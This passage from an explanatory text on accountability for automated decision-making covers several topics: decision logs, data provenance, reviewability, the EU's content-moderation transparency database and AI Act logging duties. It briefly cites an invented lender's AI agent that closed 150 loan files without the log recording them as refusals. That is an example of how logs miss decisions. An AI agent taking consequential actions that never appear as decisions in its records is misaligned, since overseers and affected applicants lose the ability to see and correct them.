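These totals do not show that New South Wales automates more than California. The New South Wales list includes local councils, planned systems and low-stakes tools, such as one that tells residents whether they need a permit to prune a tree. The 702 are also weaker evidence than the 275, because a website may describe a system that an agency has since abandoned or never finished. Weatherall and colleagues could not always tell from the wording whether something fell within their definition.

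The comparison within New South Wales is more useful because the survey and the search used the same definition. The search found more systems partly because it covered organizations that had not replied to the survey. The researchers found 150 potential systems in the public documents of 67 councils, whereas only 14 councils had reported any in the survey. The search could also find software that officials did not regard as automated decision-making or did not know their organization had.

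Officials who classify their own systems make mistakes even when they are honest, and they also have reasons to read the definition narrowly. Some officials in New South Wales told the ombudsman's staff informally that publishing details might attract unwanted scrutiny or calls to stop using a system. Reporting a system also takes paperwork, and an official who leaves one out will probably not be asked about it.

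The NSW Ombudsman concluded that voluntary reporting would never produce a comprehensive list. California's experience suggests that a legal duty to report is not enough either if each agency decides what the duty covers. The state's technology department could start from contracts, as the researchers partly did, and send each agency a list of the scoring and screening software it has bought. With such a list, the employment department would have had to answer a question about Thomson Reuters by name, which is harder to avoid than a question about high-risk systems. Contracts would not reveal rules that an agency's own staff had written, such as a cut-off in a spreadsheet. To find those, someone would have to follow individual cases through the office and see where the outcome was decided.

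## Decision logs: what a record of each decision can and cannot show

A good decision log lets someone follow any case through an office, even years later, because it holds a separate record of each decision. Nearly all software keeps logs, but programmers usually design them to find faults, so they can be useless to someone who wants to know why an organization refused her.

### Event logs and decision logs

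A technical event log lists what happened in a computer system. Suppose a city refuses a woman's application for a housing allowance. The event log might show that the tax authority's server answered a request for her income on 2 March, that officer 118 opened her file at 10:41:58 the next morning, and that its status changed to "refused" at 10:42:07. A programmer could use these entries to work out why a letter failed to print. They don't explain the refusal, because they include neither her income nor the income limit for the allowance.

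*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors are not enough when people and AI work together. Many serious failures come from confusion about who was supposed to decide or check. The paper proposes also recording when authority passes from one party to another, who made the final decision, and how the software's official role compares with its actual one. The last comparison would have helped at the invented lender, where the score was officially used to sort a queue but in practice determined who was refused.

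### One refusal, recorded in full

A decision log for the same housing application could look like this. The city, the law and the applicant are invented.

| Field | Entry | Question it answers | What the city loses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Monthly income €2,150; two people; rent €780 | Which facts led to the refusal? | The applicant cannot point out a wrong fact |
| Data source | Income: tax file for December 2025. Rent: application form | Where did each fact come from, and how old was it? | Staff cannot find other people affected by the same old data |
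| Rule version | Rule 4.2, since 1 January 2026: refuse if income is above €2,000 | What condition produced the outcome? | Nobody can rerun the case after the rule changes |
| Legal basis | Housing Support Act, section 12(1): the city "may refuse" an applicant above the limit | What gave the city the power to refuse? | Nobody can easily compare the rule with the law |
| Outcome | Refused on 3 March 2026; letter sent the same day | What happened to the applicant? | The city cannot count its refusals |
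| Reviewer | Officer 118, who could approve or refuse, accepted the software's proposal | Who could have decided differently? | Responsibility falls on "the system" |
| Time spent | File open for 9 seconds; attached payslip not opened | Did the officer examine the case? | A click looks the same as a careful review |
| Later correction | Reversed on 20 April; the February payslip showed €1,700 | Was the decision wrong, and why? | The city cannot learn from its mistakes |

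The fields are most useful together. The source and the correction show that the city relied on an old income figure after the woman's pay had fallen. If 20 other successful objections involve December tax data, the city can search for everyone it refused on the same basis, including people who never objected.

The rule also conflicts with its legal basis. It always proposes refusing someone above the limit, but the law allows the city to refuse without requiring it. The record gives no sign that the officer considered the alternative. Officials in Australia also cancelled benefits without making this kind of choice. If the log contained only "section 12(1)", a reader would have to look up the wording and might find a later version.

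The time field is weaker evidence of review than a record of whether the officer opened the payslip. Nine seconds may be enough for a simple case, and a file left open during lunch will appear to have been studied closely. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, recommends evidence of who the reviewer was, what that person had authority to decide and what would prompt them to intervene, because an organizational chart does not prove human oversight.

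Official guidance covers many of these fields. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), lists information that a log can contain, including the inputs and their source, the model version, the output and the time of each action. The list has no separate item for the legal basis or the time a reviewer spent, though a general item covers anything else needed as evidence. A city that copied the list could easily leave out both.

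### Decision provenance: following the data

The decision to refuse the woman depended on a number from another organization's computer. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) studied chains like this, in which one system's output becomes another's input. Organizations often lose track of data once it passes to another company or program. A reading from one faulty sensor could therefore cause several failures without anyone noticing that they were connected.

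One proposal is to record where data came from, what each system did with it, who was responsible at each step, and where the results went, much as a company tracks goods through a supply chain. The records should cover consequences as well as causes, so that an investigator who finds a wrong figure can trace every decision it influenced.

Decision logs could have helped lenders after Equifax issued wrong credit scores for three weeks. A lender that had recorded when each score arrived and which version of the code produced it could have identified which refusals to reconsider as soon as it learned of the error. If it had recorded only "score too low", it would have had to reopen far more cases.

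Provenance records can also trigger action while a system is running. For example, software could reject data past an expiry date or warn its owner when personal data starts going to an unexpected company. Such warnings help only if people act on them, and American commanders reportedly did not before the strike on the school in Minab.

Singh and colleagues describe two ways to collect the records. In "disclosed" provenance, programmers decide which events an application should record, which keeps the records focused but misses any event they left out. In "observed" provenance, the underlying platform, such as the operating system, records data moving between programs, whether or not the programs were designed to record it. This misses less but can produce an enormous amount of material, and it cannot capture what an employee was thinking. Singh and colleagues expect organizations to need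 both.

Cooperation between organizations may be harder than the technical work. Each company in a chain holds records that could prove it was at fault, so it has a reason to keep them incomplete. But it may also want good records to prove that another company was at fault. The proposal therefore depends on protecting records against tampering and agreeing on common standards.

### Reviewability: recording the whole process

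Tracing the woman's income would not show why the city chose a rule that always proposed refusal, or who approved the rule. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) proposed keeping records from the moment an organization considers a system until someone investigates its results.

This approach is based on English administrative law. Courts reviewing a public body's decision generally ask whether the body followed a proper process, not whether they would have reached the same result. For example, the body should have considered all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant. A judge can examine much of this without understanding how a machine-learning model works internally.

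| Stage | What to record | Example from the housing case |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | The system's purpose, its expected effects and contracts with suppliers | Whether the city's lawyers approved a rule that always proposes refusal |
| Model building | How developers chose data, trained the model and tested it | Which past applications the city used, if it trained a model |
| Decision-making | Inputs, outputs, staff actions and consequences | The record of the refusal and the letter that followed |
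| Investigation | Audits, their findings and what the organization disclosed | Whether the city looked for similar cases after the objection |

Almost everything in the sample record concerns the decision-making stage, but the Australian error began during commissioning. If the employment department's lawyers and policy staff had each written down what they believed the amendment would do, somebody might have noticed the conflict.

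Cobbe and colleagues recommend that buyers use their contracts to secure the right to audit a supplier or demand information from it. They cite an Australian who could not find out how software had calculated a rental subsidy, because the system belonged to another company and was protected as intellectual property.

They also warn against relying on manuals, because what staff do each day often differs from the official procedure. Organizations should not record everything, because a reviewer can miss the important facts in a huge file. Records should be accurate, proportionate, understandable and relevant to the people likely to ask for them. A judge, a regulator and the woman who applied for the allowance would need different extracts from the same log.

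Cobbe and colleagues propose a framework but do not test how well it works, and they acknowledge that research is needed on putting it into practice. The best evidence on logging at scale comes from online platforms.

### The EU's database of moderation decisions

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires a platform that removes or restricts a post to send the user a statement of reasons. Platforms also file these statements in a public database that the European Commission has maintained since 25 September 2023. The filed statements are anonymous and include the grounds for the decision, the type of restriction, the relevant dates, and whether software found the content and decided what to do with it.

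In early September 2026 the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed 367 active platforms and 3,804,771,378 statements from the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Reading them all at one every ten seconds, without a break, would take about 1,200 years. Platforms had marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

This percentage is a poor guide to social media. Google Shopping filed 67.8% of all statements in the database's first 100 days. A later analysis by Maynard found that Google Shopping still filed the large majority, almost all of them about product listings. The overall share of automated decisions therefore depends heavily on how Google Shopping fills in a single field.

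### Comparing the statements with the platforms' reports

Large platforms must also publish regular transparency reports with totals for their moderation. The two sources should describe the same activity, so researchers can check one against the other.

*The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) compares all 353.12 million statements that eight social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days with the platforms' own reports. X filed 466,400 statements in that time, but its report listed about 2.05 million actions in only 54 days. The report attributed 74.3% of X's actions against accounts to automation, yet X marked none of its statements as automated. TikTok, by contrast, described removal as automatic in about 95% of the relevant statements, compared with 45% in its report, which covered a partly overlapping period.

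Facebook and Instagram reported making 94% and 98% of their content removals automatically, but they marked none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. Meta may have called them partly automated because people check the software's general accuracy. Trujillo and colleagues disagreed, since nobody takes part in the individual removals. Their objection seems right, because a later accuracy check may improve the software but does not mean that a person reviewed a particular post.

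The European Commission then standardised the transparency reports from July 2025 and matched the database's categories to those in the reports so that researchers could compare them at scale. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) tested the result with 630.27 million statements from the same eight platforms, covering the second half of 2025. The table compares the actions that platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their terms.

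| Platform | Statements in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
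| X | None | 20.87 million |

For Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest, the number of actions reported and the number filed in the database were within 10% of each other. YouTube reported more than 170 times as many actions as it filed. For advertisements, however, YouTube's two totals were almost the same, at 48.98 million and 48.25 million, so the company can evidently file complete statements for part of its business.

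Different labels explain some of the gaps. Snapchat filed about 1.76 million statements as responses to notices of illegal content, while its report listed only 2,961 such actions. But even if all those statements belonged in the table, Snapchat would still be more than 17 million short.

Prompt filing did not guarantee complete records. LinkedIn filed every day with almost no delay, but its report listed about 27 times as many actions of this kind as the database did. X filed nothing on 52 days, and its median delay was 30.9 days. Facebook and Instagram still marked no decisions as fully automated more than two years after the database opened.

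The comparison cannot establish which source is right or why they differ, and it cannot find actions that a platform left out of both. According to Trujillo and colleagues, *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) proposed also checking the database and the reports against platforms' internal data. This would be a much stronger test, but regulators would need access to that data.

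### What researchers have learned from the database

Much of the research on the database is about whether its contents are reliable. *Automated Transparency* (2024) examined 131 million statements from November 2023 and found some gains in transparency, but also compliance problems. The database's structure gave platforms a lot of discretion over what they disclosed.

Researchers who assume the statements are accurate can reach doubtful conclusions. Chiara Drolsbach and Nicolas Pröllochs examined the first 60 days of statements and found that most moderation was automated, with X as the main exception. X's report contradicts their finding about X. X also labelled 99.8% of its early statements as about synthetic media, such as AI-generated images, although its report mainly described spam accounts, violent speech and abuse.

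Platforms' statements usually cite the terms of service without identifying the provision a user broke, so several other research teams have used language models to match the statements to particular clauses. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) applies this method to the database's categories. The matches suggest which clause fits but don't establish which one the platform applied.

The database has still been useful. Researchers compared its figures with those in the platforms' reports and found errors that would have been hard to detect from either source alone.

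### Logging duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require logs for high-risk AI systems from December 2027 at the earliest. *Article 12* of the Act requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes, monitor the system after its sale, and check how it is operating.

Article 12 specifies minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result. The article names no such fields for benefits software. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that an ordinary event log would not satisfy the law where people and AI make high-risk decisions together. That is a reasonable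 reading of the traceability requirement, but a supplier could argue that the wording requires less.

Article 19 requires suppliers to keep the automatic logs under their control, and Article 26 places the same duty on organizations that use the systems. Both must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and at least six months, unless other laws, especially on data protection, provide otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions under EU governance rules must keep the logs with the documentation that financial law requires.

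Six months would often be too short. In Australia, the external lawyers' warning came about 17 months after the unlawful cancellations began. If the employment department had kept its logs for only six months, by then it would have lost records from roughly the first 11 months. The AI Act would not have applied to that software, but a benefits agency in Europe could also take more than a year to discover a mistake. Keeping records at least until people can no longer appeal or claim compensation would be safer.

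The words "under their control" create another gap. If a supplier runs the software on its own servers, a city may have no logs to keep. The supplier would still have its own duty to keep logs, but the city would need a contract that gives it access to them.

The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires organizations to monitor high-risk systems. If they have reason to think that using a system as instructed may create certain risks, including to people's rights, they must inform the supplier and the authorities and suspend its use. A log can give them that reason only if somebody examines it.

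### Decisions that never enter the log

A program records a step as a decision only if someone designed it to. The first version of the EU database had no way to identify an account as the target of a restriction, so Facebook and Instagram listed more than half of their cases under the content type "other" and added that the targets were accounts.

An AI agent can cause a similar problem. The log of the invented lender's agent, which closed 150 loan files over missing payslips, would probably show 150 changes of status but no refusals. The lender could find the refusals by checking what happened to each of the 400 applicants, since 150 would have no loan and no recorded decision. Observed provenance would also help, because it could capture the status changes even if nobody had thought of them as refusals.

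### A wrong rule with perfect records

Australia's cancellations were unlawful, but the log of each one could still have recorded the right facts, the current rule, the officer's name and the correct section of the law.

To find this kind of error, someone has to test the software against the law. A lawyer who has not seen the programmers' instructions could use the statute to write sample cases and list the outcomes it allows for each. The software fails the test if it can never produce one of those outcomes. Staff should repeat the test whenever the law changes. If the log links every rule to its legal basis, a separate program can alert staff when an amendment affects a rule.

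Moderation records can also look complete when the decision is wrong. Independent dispute bodies overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of the disputes they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. This shows that a second look at the content can change the result, but 52% is not the error rate for moderation as a whole, because people who pursue a dispute that far probably have stronger cases than most.

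### Too many records to read

Nobody can read billions of records, so organizations need to choose samples carefully. Suppose an agency makes a million decisions a year under 200 rules and has time to check 2,000 of them. A random sample would include only about two decisions made under a rule that accounts for 0.1% of cases. If the agency instead checked ten decisions under each rule, it would have a much better chance of noticing a faulty rare rule for the same amount of work. It would then need to give the common rules more weight when estimating its overall error rate.

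Between these checks, alerts can draw attention to patterns. An agency could count successful appeals for each rule and data source, just as a platform could count them for each entry in a matching bank. AESIA gives the example of software for staff promotions that warns of possible discrimination when it frequently favours candidates of one gender or ethnicity. Staff must respond promptly to such warnings, which did not happen with Meta's alarm about the Colombian cartoon. Random checks are still necessary because alerts find only the patterns that somebody chose to look for.

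### Records that expose people

The sample record reveals the woman's income and household, as well as the officer's working habits. Anyone who misused a full set of such records could do serious harm. Cobbe and colleagues warn that law enforcement and surveillance programmes might also take an interest in them.

The EU database reduces this risk by leaving out the posts and the users' identities, but without them outsiders can't check whether a removal was correct. Even an official dispute body can have this problem. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) reports that in the vast majority of account suspension cases, platforms were unable or unwilling to provide the content the centre needed for an independent review.

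An organization can keep the most sensitive documents, such as payslips, separate from the main log and link them to it with a reference number. Most staff can then study patterns in the log without opening those documents. Cobbe and colleagues recommend access controls, encryption and a record of who has consulted the log. AESIA adds that organizations should securely delete records after an appropriate period.

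Individual employees should not decide what to delete. The Dutch tax official who deleted his searches on benefit applicants' nationality protected their data but destroyed evidence that investigators needed.
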